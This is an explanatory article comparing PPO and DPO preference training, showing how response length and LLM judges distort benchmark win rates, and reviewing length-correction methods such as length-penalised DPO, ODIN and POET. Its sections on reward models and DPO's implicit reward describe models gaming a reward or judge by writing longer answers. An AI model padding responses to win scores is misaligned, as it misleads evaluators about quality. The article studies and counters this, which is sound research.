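# How response length and AI judges distort comparisons of PPO and DPO

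## What are PPO and DPO, and how are they compared?

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) and Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) are two methods for training a language model on preferences, meaning records of which of two responses a person or another AI liked better. Developers apply them late in training, after the model has learned to predict text from a very large collection of documents and has practised imitating good example answers. The imitation stage is called supervised fine-tuning (SFT), and the resulting SFT model can already follow instructions and hold a conversation. Preference training then makes the kinds of response that people favour more likely and the others less likely.

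PPO is a general reinforcement learning algorithm from 2017 that researchers later adopted for language models. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced DPO, which trains models on preferences without reinforcement learning. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) described the two as the most popular algorithms for learning from preferences. Experiments are needed to determine which one produces better models, and the answer depends a good deal on how the experimenters measure quality.

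### Preference pairs and the reward model

Both methods start from preference pairs, each consisting of a prompt and two responses, one marked as chosen and the other as rejected. Human annotators or another language model can mark the responses, or developers can infer the labels from votes on public forum comments. A pair records which response is better but not how much better it is.

To get from orderings to numbers, both methods use a statistical model of paired comparisons that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. The Bradley–Terry model assumes that every response $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden score, its reward $r(x,y)$, and that the chance of one response beating another depends only on the gap between their rewards:

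$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

When two responses have equal rewards, each wins half the time. A gap of one unit gives the response with the higher reward a 73% chance of winning, and a gap of two units gives it an 88% chance. Only the gap matters, so adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a given prompt doesn't change the predictions, a property DPO depends on.

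A reward model is a network that estimates these hidden scores. Developers usually take the SFT model and replace its last layer with one that outputs a single number. They then train it on preference pairs to minimise

$$\mathcal{L}_R = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

where $y_w$ is the chosen response and $y_l$ the rejected one. The loss is close to zero when the chosen response outscores the rejected one by a wide margin, and grows when the order is wrong. Once trained, the reward model can score any response at all, including responses unlike anything the annotators saw. Its scores for those are much less trustworthy.

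### PPO

That weakness is why PPO does not simply maximise the reward. A language model free to pursue a high score would drift towards text on which the reward model is inaccurate, or would settle on a handful of high-scoring answers. The objective therefore includes a KL penalty, a cost for moving away from a reference model, which is normally the SFT model:

$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$$

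Here $\pi_\theta$ stands for the probabilities that the model in training assigns to responses, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ for those the reference model assigns, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The constant $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalizes divergence from the reference model.

The whole procedure has three steps:

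1. Train the SFT model on example answers.
2. Train a reward model on preference pairs.
3. Let the language model generate responses to a set of prompts, score them with the reward model, adjust the language model, and repeat with fresh responses.

The third step is the most complex. In Ivison and colleagues' implementation, the reward is applied at the last token of a response (a token is a word or a piece of one), while every token has its own share of the KL penalty. Another network, the value model, estimates how much more reward an unfinished response will receive. PPO makes tokens more likely if they lead to more reward than estimated, and less likely if they lead to less. It also clips each adjustment to limit how much one batch of responses can change the model.

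PPO is much slower than DPO. In these experiments, generating responses took more than 95% of PPO's training time. Training a 13-billion-parameter model with PPO took three days, plus about ten hours for the reward model, compared with nine hours for DPO.

### DPO

Rafailov and colleagues began with the same KL-penalised objective. For any given reward function, mathematicians can write down the exact model that maximises it:

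$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{1}{\beta}\,r(x,y)\Big)$$

The formula multiplies the reference model's probability for each response by a factor that grows with the reward, then rescales the results so that the probabilities add up to one. If the reference model gives two responses equal probability and their rewards differ by exactly $\beta$, the one with the higher reward ends up about 2.7 times as likely as the other. The formula is hard to use directly because the rescaling term $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response to the prompt, which is far too many to compute.

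The way round it is to read the formula backwards. Taking logarithms and rearranging expresses the reward in terms of the best model for that reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

Now put this expression into the Bradley–Terry model. The two responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so the term with $Z(x)$ is the same for both and disappears in the subtraction. What remains contains only probabilities that language models can compute directly, and it fits straight into the reward model's loss:

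$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

The language model acts as its own reward model, with $\beta$ times the log of the probability ratio as the implicit reward. Each training step raises the probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one, with larger updates for pairs that the implicit reward currently ranks incorrectly. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) explains that the KL constraint enters through the reference model inside the loss. DPO therefore needs no separate KL term. It also needs no separate reward model, no value model and no new responses during training.

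### When the two coincide

Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, the rewriting loses nothing, because any reward function that fits the Bradley–Terry model corresponds to some language model, apart from a constant for each prompt that doesn't affect preferences. In an ideal case, PPO and DPO therefore arrive at the same model. This requires preferences that follow Bradley–Terry, enough pairs to cover every response the model might give, a network flexible enough to represent the solution, and training that finds it. None of these conditions fully holds in practice. Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) prove in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* that when the pairs leave some responses uncovered, models that PPO's objective rules out can still minimize DPO's loss.

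PPO and DPO differ most tangibly in the text they learn from. PPO trains on responses the current model has just produced, while DPO trains on a fixed dataset whose responses often come from other models. Ivison and colleagues compared the methods on "exactly the same data", meaning identical labelled pairs, but they acknowledge that PPO also trained on extra text that its model generated. Iterative DPO narrows this gap by repeating DPO in rounds, each time on fresh responses from the current model, labelled by a reward model or another checker.

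### Benchmarks that rest on preference

*Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) divides benchmarks by whether the score depends on a known correct answer or on somebody's preference. Open-ended requests, such as a travel article or advice on a difficult email, have no correct answer to check against, so responses to them are scored by preference. Asking people is slow and expensive, so researchers often use an LLM judge instead, a language model that picks the better of two responses or scores a single response.

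The usual summary is the win rate, the share of prompts on which the judge prefers a model's response to a comparison response. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, define it for a model $m$ and a baseline model $b$ as

$$\mathrm{winrate}(m,b) = 100 \cdot \mathbb{E}_x\big[f(z_m, z_b, x)\big]$$

where $z_m$ and $z_b$ are the two responses to prompt $x$, and $f$ is the verdict: 1 for the model, 0 for the baseline, or a probability in between if the judge expresses one. A model compared with itself scores 50%. The number describes a model only in relation to one baseline and one judge, and it can change a great deal if either does.

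AlpacaEval applies this formula to 805 instructions, chosen to resemble what users typed into the public demo of Alpaca, an early open chatbot. Version 1 compares each response with one from text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model. Version 2 uses the much stronger GPT-4 Turbo as both the baseline and the judge. The SFT model that Ivison and colleagues started from scored 78.9% on version 1 but only 5.0% on version 2. According to *RainbowPO* (2024), the benchmark's makers validated it against 20,000 human annotations.

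Response length can strongly affect AlpacaEval's raw win rate. When Dubois and colleagues asked a version of GPT-4 Turbo to answer in as much detail as possible, its win rate rose from 50% to 64.3%. When they asked it to be concise, the rate fell to 22.9%. AlpacaEval 2 can also report a length-controlled (LC) win rate, a statistical estimate of what the win rate would be if both responses had the same length. Some papers use "AlpacaEval 2" to mean only the length-controlled figure, while others report both figures under that name.

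MT-Bench scores a model's answers without comparing them to a baseline. For *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) wrote 80 two-turn questions, ten in each of eight categories such as writing, reasoning, mathematics and coding. One question asks for a blog post about a trip to Hawaii, then for a rewrite in which every sentence begins with the letter A. GPT-4 marks each turn out of ten, and the score is the average of the 160 marks. That average is not corrected for length, and Zheng and colleagues found that LLM judges can favour padded answers. The test is also small. In *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024) estimated that it could confidently tell apart only 22.6% of the pairs among twenty well-known models.

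Li and colleagues built Arena-Hard-Auto, usually called Arena-Hard, to tell models apart more clearly, and it separated 87.4% of the same pairs. They automatically selected its 500 demanding prompts, many of them technical, from 200,000 written by real users. The baseline is a March 2023 version of GPT-4. The default judge, GPT-4 Turbo, first writes its own answer, then states on a five-point scale which response it prefers and how strongly. It sees every pair of responses twice, with the order swapped. Length affects these scores too. An instruction to answer in more detail raised the score of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, from 44.5 to 53.5, but the advantage vanished once Li and colleagues adjusted the scores for length and formatting.

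Chatbot Arena ranks models by human votes. A visitor types any prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models side by side, and votes for one of them, for a tie, or for "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. It computes the ranking with the Bradley–Terry model, applied to whole models rather than to single responses as in PPO and DPO. The site opened in spring 2023 and was later renamed LMArena. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reported a total of more than three million votes. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, still describe the leaderboard as a widely cited measure of quality.

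Length also influences human voters. Chatbot Arena's operators publish a separate ranking that adjusts for answer length and for formatting such as headings, bold type and lists. This influence matters for the automatic benchmarks too, because their makers check them against Chatbot Arena. Dubois and colleagues call Chatbot Arena a "silver standard" and warn that its voters may attend more to surface features than to qualities that are hard to verify, such as factual accuracy.

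### Benchmarks with a fixed check

Verifiable benchmarks score responses without using preference judgments. GSM8K consists of school math word problems. Ivison and colleagues let the model write out its reasoning, then compared the last number in its response with the correct answer. HumanEval+ asks for short computer programs, and a program passes if it gives the right output on a set of tests. Ivison and colleagues gave a model credit for a problem if at least one of ten attempts passed. IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions that a script can check, such as writing more than 400 words. A response counts as correct only if it follows every such instruction in the prompt.

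Padding doesn't raise scores on GSM8K or HumanEval+, because extra text doesn't make a wrong answer right. Longer responses can still score higher if the extra text is reasoning that leads the model to the right answer. On IFEval, length affects the score when the prompt specifies a length, but then it is part of the task. However, these tests don't measure most of what people want from a chatbot, such as a clear explanation or a suitable tone.

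### Current practice

The chat benchmarks date from 2023 and 2024, and their baseline models are long out of date, but researchers still use the benchmarks. In *Uniform Information Density-Based Preference Optimization* (October 2026), Li and Xu presented a relative of DPO that favours responses whose information density changes smoothly from word to word. They tested it on AlpacaEval 2, Arena-Hard and MT-Bench, mainly against SimPO, a DPO variant that needs no reference model.

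Li and Xu's results depend heavily on the judge. To save time and money, they used Llama-3.3 70B, an open model, for most of the judging and GPT-4 Turbo only for part of AlpacaEval 2. On the same prompts and against the same baseline, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, before any further training, had a raw win rate of 25.3% with GPT-4 Turbo as judge and 43.7% with Llama-3.3 70B. The order of the two methods also flipped. In length-controlled win rate, SimPO led by 51.9% to 49.0% under GPT-4 Turbo and trailed by 60.8% to 63.2% under Llama-3.3 70B, though both gaps are about as large as the random error they observed.

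Response length also affected the win rates. Li and Xu trained two versions of another small model, Mistral-7B-Instruct, with different forms of their reward. The first averaged 2,895 tokens per response and had a raw win rate of 33.3%, while the second averaged 1,550 tokens and had 23.2%. When length was controlled for, the second version led by 34.3% to 31.3%. That lead is uncertain, because each win rate has a standard error of about 1.5 points, but the first version's ten-point advantage disappeared.

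Judged and verifiable benchmarks can also give directly conflicting results. Ivison and colleagues used PPO to train two models from the same SFT model, on the same prompts, with reward models of the same size. The only difference was the preference pairs used to train the reward models. One reward model was trained on a mixture of six datasets, and the other on UltraFeedback alone, which GPT-4 had labelled. They used the length-controlled version of AlpacaEval 2.

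| Reward model's training data | AlpacaEval 2 win rate | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Mixture of six datasets | 31.6% | 51.5% |
| UltraFeedback only | 26.7% | 58.0% |

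## Why do PPO and DPO change the length of answers?

Both PPO and DPO tend to make a model's answers longer. In *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023), PPO training increased the average answer length of a model that answers general questions from 100 tokens to 230. DPO still has this effect on newer models. In *BA-DPO* (Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi, 2026), DPO training on the judgments of 227 human annotators took a small Qwen model from 289 tokens per answer to 385, and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model from 310 to 378.

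The change in length starts with the preference pairs, where the chosen response is usually the longer one. This imbalance tends to be far too small to explain answers twice as long, so some part of the training must amplify it. In PPO that part is mostly the reward model, but in DPO it is harder to identify.

### PPO and the reward model

Singhal and colleagues tried to measure how much of PPO's improvement was due to length. They used three sets of preference pairs, all about helpfulness but with labels from different sources. In WebGPT, people compared long answers to general questions. In Stack, the better answer was the one with more upvotes on a technical question-and-answer site. In RLCD, a language model wrote both responses but was told to make one unhelpful, so the pairs needed no human labels. For each dataset, they trained a reward model and then ran PPO on a 7-billion-parameter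 Llama model.

A rule that always picks the longer response would match the labels 55.7% of the time on WebGPT, 59.6% on Stack and 63.1% on RLCD. The reward models' scores followed length much more closely than the labels did. Among eight responses to the same prompt, the correlation between length and score averaged 0.72 on WebGPT, 0.55 on Stack and 0.67 on RLCD, where 1 would mean that score rises in a straight line with length.

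To find out why, Singhal and colleagues followed individual pairs through the reward model's training. On most pairs, the reward model never became confident about which response was better. When it was confident, it usually favored the longer response, whether it was right or wrong. They suspect that a minority of easy pairs, which can be decided by length alone, has a disproportionate effect on what the reward model learns. *ODIN* (2024) reports a similar pattern on OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations that volunteers wrote and ranked. An ordinary reward model identified the chosen response 86.8% of the time when it was the longer of the two, but only 39.3% of the time when it was the shorter, which is worse than chance.

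PPO then trains the model to produce text that scores highly, and writing more is a dependable way to raise the score. To separate the effect of length from other improvements, Singhal and colleagues sorted responses into bands 20 tokens wide and compared the average reward before and after PPO within each band. They then averaged the differences, weighted by the number of responses in each band, to estimate how much reward PPO gained without moving to longer answers.

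| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average tokens, SFT model | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average tokens after PPO | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Total gain in reward | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Gain at similar length | 0.02 | 0.48 | 0.25 |
| Share of gain at similar length | 2% | 53% | 27% |

Singhal and colleagues conclude that PPO's improvements disappear at similar lengths in two of the three settings. That fairly describes WebGPT, but on RLCD about a quarter of the gain remained. The WebGPT figure is also less reliable, because the answers from before and after PPO hardly overlapped in length. With a KL penalty three times as strong, which kept the lengths closer together, 15% of the gain remained on WebGPT and 19% on RLCD. All these numbers measure gains in the reward model's score, not in quality.

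Their next experiment did without a reward model altogether. They ran PPO with a formula that takes account of nothing except the number of tokens:

$$R(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{|y|}{L} - 1\right|$$

Here $|y|$ is the length of the response and $L$ is a target length, set at 156 tokens for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. A panel of simulated annotators, built on OpenAI models, compared each model's answers with the SFT model's. The length-only model won 56% of comparisons on WebGPT, 64% on RLCD and 59% on Stack, while standard PPO won 58%, 63% and 58% respectively.

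Two other results from the same experiment suggest that the simulated annotators were not just counting words. On WebGPT, the longest of eight answers from the SFT model averaged 141 tokens, compared with 118 for the length-only model, yet won only 48% of the time. When Singhal and colleagues removed the KL penalty from the length-only training, the answers grew to 167 tokens but the win rate fell to 53%. So training for length under a KL penalty changes more than length. Their guess is that the penalty discourages repetitive filler, so the model reaches the target by being more descriptive. Even so, training with reward models built from tens of thousands of preference pairs raised the win rate hardly more than training for a length target.

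If the problem comes from the reward model, changing PPO itself shouldn't help much, and mostly it didn't. Singhal and colleagues tried a stronger KL penalty, an explicit length penalty, a rescaled reward, and dropping very long outputs from training. Answers were longer than the SFT model's in every run that worked, and the win rate against standard PPO was always below 50%. The length penalty and dropping long outputs each worked on only one of the three datasets.

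Changes to the preference pairs had larger effects. On Stack, the researchers balanced the pairs by length, discarding some until longer and shorter responses won equally often at every size of length difference. PPO with the resulting reward model wrote 148 tokens on average, compared with the SFT model's 203, and beat standard PPO in 57% of comparisons. On WebGPT, they added pairs in which any response to the prompt was preferred to a good response to a different prompt. This halved the correlation between reward and length and shortened the average answer from 230 tokens to 139, with a win rate of 49% against standard PPO. Balancing didn't work on every dataset. On RLCD, the correlation barely changed, and on WebGPT, the reward model's accuracy fell to 52.6%, little better than guessing.

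PPO didn't lengthen answers when Singhal and colleagues used it with another reward model, which they had trained to recognise harmless responses. That model's scores had a mild negative correlation with length, perhaps because refusals are both short and safe.

The update rule itself can also add length, as it does in GRPO, a later reinforcement learning method. According to *RL in Name Only?* (2025), GRPO divides the penalty for a wrong answer evenly among its tokens, so a long wrong answer gets a smaller penalty per token than a short one, and wrong answers get longer during training.

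### DPO and the sum over tokens

DPO has no separate reward model, so its length increase needs another explanation. The obvious place to look is the implicit reward. A language model assigns a probability to each token in turn, and the probability of a whole response is the product of these. The logarithm of a product is a sum, and the implicit reward is therefore a sum with one term for every token, as *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence* (2024) points out:

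$$\hat r(x,y) = \beta \sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

When training starts, the model and its reference are identical, so every term in the implicit reward is zero and a 500-token response has the same reward as a 50-token one. Once the model starts to change, the same change per token has a larger total effect on a longer response. For example, if training raises the log-probability of every token by 0.02 and $\beta$ is 0.1, the implicit reward rises by 0.2 for a 100-token response and by 0.6 for a 300-token one. Small, uniform changes that have nothing to do with content can therefore widen the gap in implicit reward between a long chosen response and a short rejected one.

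Some of those changes affect when the model stops. A 300-token response continues past hundreds of points where it could have ended, so making it more likely tends to make carrying on more likely. When the rejected response is short, DPO makes its early ending less likely. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reaches the same conclusion from the gradient: DPO pushes the model towards verbosity if chosen responses are systematically longer. *Earlier Tokens Contribute More* (2025) examined the loss on 1,000 pairs and found that DPO prioritizes pairs whose chosen response is longer.

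Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization*, make a stronger claim, that DPO's loss is inherently oversensitive to long responses. They compare how much the loss changes with the probability of each response and find that the ratio of the two effects is

$$\left|\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}/\partial \pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\partial \mathcal{L}/\partial \pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}\right| = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}$$

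Every extra token lowers a response's probability, so a chosen response that is longer than the rejected one usually has a far smaller probability, and the ratio of the rejected response's probability to the chosen one's becomes enormous. The algebra is correct, but it proves less than Liu and colleagues want it to. Training changes these probabilities only by adjusting the network's parameters, and the ratio cancels in the gradient DPO follows, so the log-probabilities of the two responses have equal weight. Length still has an effect because each log-probability is a sum over tokens, but this also makes training push down long rejected responses. Liu and colleagues respond that making a long rejected response less likely doesn't necessarily make short answers more likely, whereas making a long chosen response more likely does favour long answers.

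A result from Ferrara and colleagues fits the idea that DPO treats length differently from other features. Their annotators favoured longer answers and answers with Markdown formatting about equally, choosing each roughly 73% of the time. DPO added 96 tokens to the small model's answers but raised the share with Markdown by only 3.5 percentage points, which is within the random variation between runs. The two increases are hard to compare directly, so this is only weak evidence.

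### Lengths outside the data

The size of the increase still needs explaining. Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model with DPO on two datasets with hardly any length bias. In Anthropic's dialogue data, the chosen responses averaged 79.6 tokens and the rejected ones 75.7; in a set of Reddit post summaries, the averages were 37.9 and 35.2. Yet DPO produced answers about twice as long as those in the data. The answers grew longer as they lowered $\beta$, loosening the tie to the reference model.

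On the dialogue data, DPO had almost doubled the length of answers after a tenth of the first pass through the preference pairs. The win rate peaked at that point, although the answers kept getting longer. Park and colleagues think that DPO first learned to write longer answers, which raised the win rate because the judge favors length, and then failed to learn anything subtler.

Their explanation is that DPO's implicit reward goes wrong outside the lengths it was trained on. They found that this reward had little or no correlation with length on the dataset's responses, but that length accounted for 30% to 46% of its variation on responses the DPO model had written. The dataset contains few answers as long as the model's, so few pairs could teach the model that an answer was too long. This would make DPO's problem much like PPO's, where the reward model also has to score text unlike its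 training data. The similarity is surprising because DPO never generates a response during training.

However, part of that correlation follows from how the implicit reward is calculated. When a model generates its own text, it tends to choose tokens to which it assigns a higher probability than the reference model does, so the log-ratio at each step averages above zero. That average is the KL divergence for the step, which can't be negative. The implicit reward is proportional to the sum of these log-ratios, so it tends to be larger for longer answers. Some link between length and implicit reward would therefore appear in the output of any model that training has changed, whether or not it rambles. The doubling in length is a firm observation, but the explanation for it, though plausible, is less certain.

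### A price for every token

Park and colleagues' remedy is to charge for length. They go back to the KL-penalised objective from which both methods start and subtract a cost $\alpha$ for each token:

$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y) - \alpha |y|\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$$

This is the old problem with $r(x,y) - \alpha|y|$ in place of $r(x,y)$, so the old solution applies with the same substitution:

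$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y) - \alpha|y|}{\beta}\Big)$$

Taking logarithms and solving for the reward moves the length term to the other side, where its sign changes:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x) + \alpha |y|$$

In the Bradley–Terry model the terms with $Z(x)$ cancel as before, but the length terms don't, because the two responses differ in length. The loss becomes

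$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)} + \alpha\big(|y_w| - |y_l|\big)\right)\right]$$

When $\alpha$ is zero, this is ordinary DPO. The plus sign is correct, although it may seem to reward long chosen responses. The length term already accounts for part of the annotator's preference, so the language model's probabilities have to change less to account for the rest.

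In a hypothetical example, the chosen response has 180 tokens and the rejected one has 100, with $\beta = 0.1$ and $\alpha = 0.01$, a value Park and colleagues used for the dialogue data. Partway through training, the log of the probability ratio is $+2$ for the chosen response and $-1$ for the rejected one.

- Ordinary DPO puts $0.1 \times (2 + 1) = 0.3$ into the sigmoid. The predicted chance that the chosen response wins is 57%, and the loss is 0.55.
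- The length term adds $0.01 \times (180 - 100) = 0.8$, for a total of 1.1. The predicted chance rises to 75%, and the loss falls to 0.29.
- If the chosen response is the one with 100 tokens, the length term is $-0.8$ and the total $-0.5$. The predicted chance is 38%, and the loss is 0.97.

The strength of each DPO update is proportional to one minus the model's predicted chance that the chosen response is preferred. This difference is 0.43 in ordinary DPO, 0.25 when the chosen response is long and 0.62 when it is short. Updates are therefore about two and a half times as strong when the chosen response is short as when it is long.

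The penalty also changes where training converges. Suppose annotators would pick the 180-token response 75% of the time, which corresponds to a reward gap of 1.1. Ordinary DPO reaches this gap only when the two log-ratios differ by 11, which multiplies the reference model's odds of the long response relative to the short one by about 60,000. With the length penalty, a difference of 3 is enough, and the odds rise about twentyfold.

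Someone has to choose $\alpha$ by deciding how much length is worth, because it can't be determined from the preference pairs. Ferrara and colleagues prove that adding a fixed amount to the reward of every long response, while subtracting the same amount from every annotator's bias towards long responses, leaves the predicted votes unchanged. The votes can be used to tell whether one annotator has a stronger bias than another, but no number of votes can separate a bias that all annotators share from a real advantage of longer answers.

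Correcting for length can go too far. Ferrara and colleagues tried Park and colleagues' method with $\alpha$ at 0.005, and it removed 77% of the tokens that DPO had added to the small model's answers and 89% of those added to the larger model's. But the implicit reward then favoured the shorter response in pairs of unequal length, so the correction had overshot. At 0.02, the small model's answers fell to 138 tokens, less than half the reference model's length, and more of them contained Markdown than after ordinary DPO. Ferrara and colleagues' own method estimates the annotators' bias during training and removed about half of the added length. How much it removes also depends on a choice, since by default it keeps the reference model's tendencies.

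### Training without the length incentive

Park and colleagues tested whether preference training teaches more than length by adding a length penalty to DPO and comparing models of similar average length, with GPT-4 as the judge. Models with the penalty and a low $\beta$ wrote answers about as long as those of ordinary DPO with a high $\beta$, and their win rates were higher by close to 20% on the dialogue data and close to 15% on the summaries. The comparison did not control for distance from the reference model, because the lower $\beta$ also let those models change more. At the same $\beta$, the penalty made answers much shorter and barely affected the win rate. It rose slightly for dialogue and fell slightly for summaries, but neither change was statistically significant. Since GPT-4 tends to favour long answers, a similar win rate with much shorter ones is a good result.

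For PPO, *ODIN* repairs the reward model. It gives the network two outputs, one for quality ($r^Q$) and one for length ($r^L$). Their sum has to predict the annotators' choices, while an additional loss pulls the two apart:

$$\mathcal{L}_L = \big|\rho(r^Q, |y|)\big| - \rho(r^L, |y|)$$

Here $\rho$ is the correlation across a batch of responses. The loss is lowest when the quality output is uncorrelated with length and the length output is perfectly correlated with it. Another term keeps the two outputs from relying on the same internal features. After training, the researchers discard the length output and give PPO only the quality score.

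The rank correlation between reward and length fell from 0.42 to 0.01, while accuracy in predicting the annotators' choices dropped only from 70.1% to 69.2%. Some length bias remained, though. When annotators chose the shorter response, the new reward model identified their choice 45.4% of the time, up from 39.3% but still below half.

The researchers then trained Vicuna, a 7-billion-parameter model, with each kind of reward model under many settings, and plotted GPT-4's verdicts against average answer length. From about 210 tokens upwards, the best models trained with the repaired reward scored higher at every length than the best trained with the ordinary one, even though the ordinary reward was also tried with length penalties and a larger search over settings. Eight college students also compared pairs of models with similar average lengths, around 220, 238 and 265 tokens, and preferred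 the models trained with the repaired reward at all three lengths.

These results don't settle how PPO compares with DPO. The researchers trained Vicuna with DPO on the same preference data and included it in their plot, but their head-to-head tests at equal length compared the two kinds of reward model. They also searched over five settings for PPO, so its best results reflect a good deal of tuning.

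Within DPO, Liu and colleagues reduce the weight of the extra tokens. If the shorter response in a pair has $m$ tokens, they leave the first $m$ tokens of the longer one untouched and raise the probability of each later token to a power $a$ between 0 and 1:

$$\hat\pi_\theta(y\mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{m} p_t \prod_{t=m+1}^{|y|} p_t^{\,a}$$

At $a = 1$, the modified loss is ordinary DPO. At $a = 0.5$, each extra token counts half as much in the implicit reward, and at $a = 0$ the extra tokens don't count at all. Liu and colleagues tested the method on six models. Llama-3-8B-Instruct averaged 326 tokens on AlpacaEval 2 before training, 393 after DPO and 308 with the modified loss. Its length-controlled win rate was 38.3% before training, 40.2% after DPO and 44.0% with the modified loss. The other five models followed the same pattern, with answers 8% to 38% shorter than DPO's across the two benchmarks.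 The comparison is somewhat biased in the method's favor, because they tried ten values of $a$ for each model and chose the best one by its benchmark results.

An exponent of zero was never best, so the extra text evidently contains something worth learning. The best exponent was between 0.3 and 0.6 for the three instruct models, and it was 0.1 to 0.2 lower for their base versions.

*Towards Bridging the Reward-Generation Gap in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Xiao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces POET, a method that eliminates the length difference within every pair by cutting the longer response to the length of the shorter one before training. The reason is different here, because POET is meant to address how DPO gives the first tokens of a response no more weight than the hundreds that follow, even though the opening largely determines how good the rest will be.

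| Starting model | Training | LC win rate | Raw win rate | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Base 7B | DPO | 12.9% | 10.6% | 1,569 |
| | DPO + POET | 24.7% | 17.7% | 1,401 |
| Llama-3-Base 8B | DPO | 16.9% | 14.4% | 1,644 |
| | DPO + POET | 28.4% | 21.4% | 1,403 |
| Llama-3-Instruct 8B | DPO | 65.9% | 63.3% | 1,998 |
| | DPO + POET | 70.4% | 58.2% | 1,615 |
| Gemma-2-Instruct 9B | DPO | 78.4% | 76.1% | 2,026 |
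| | DPO + POET | 79.7% | 72.2% | 1,756 |

POET's largest gain on AlpacaEval 2 was 11.8 points in length-controlled win rate, for Mistral-Base, whose raw win rate rose by 7.1 points. Both base models improved on both measures while writing shorter answers, which is hard to attribute to a judge's preference for length. The instruct models' length-controlled win rates rose but their raw win rates fell, so whether POET helped them depends on which measure is used. On Arena-Hard, without any adjustment for length, Llama-3-Instruct fell from 36.3% to 29.1%.

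Several of Xiao and colleagues' other results suggest that POET does more than discourage long answers. When they cut both responses to half their own length, which leaves one longer than the other, Mistral-Base reached a length-controlled win rate of 17.2%, compared with 24.7% when the lengths were equal. When they combined POET with SimPO, the DPO variant without a reference model, both base models gave longer answers and their win rates still improved. In a separate test on harmful requests, the share of safe responses from Mistral-Base rose from 45.2% to 82.1%. This fits their argument about openings, because a refusal is usually recognisable from its first words. They acknowledge, however, that if the decisive part of a response comes at the end, as in a mathematical solution, cutting the end off could remove the reason one response was better.

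Corrections for length that work on one dataset don't always work on another. SamPO, which *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance* introduced, calculates the reward from a random sample of tokens so that the longer response doesn't gain an advantage from having more of them. It shortened DPO's answers by 16% in Xiao and colleagues' experiments with Mistral-Base. But when Ferrara and colleagues used it with their annotators' judgments, the small model's answers were 9% longer than with ordinary DPO.

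### Is either method inherently the longer writer?

A side experiment by Singhal and colleagues, who ran DPO on their three datasets, gives the closest thing to a direct answer. DPO's answers averaged 164 tokens on WebGPT, 248 on Stack and 68 on RLCD, compared with 230, 257 and 94 for PPO. PPO's answers were longer on all three datasets, and on RLCD PPO added almost four times as many tokens as DPO did. But a limit of 256 tokens per answer left almost no room for a difference on Stack. More importantly, answer length depends on how far each method moves from the SFT model, and the experiment didn't equalise that. A lower $\beta$ would have lengthened DPO's answers, and a stronger KL penalty cut PPO's average on WebGPT from 230 tokens to 120.

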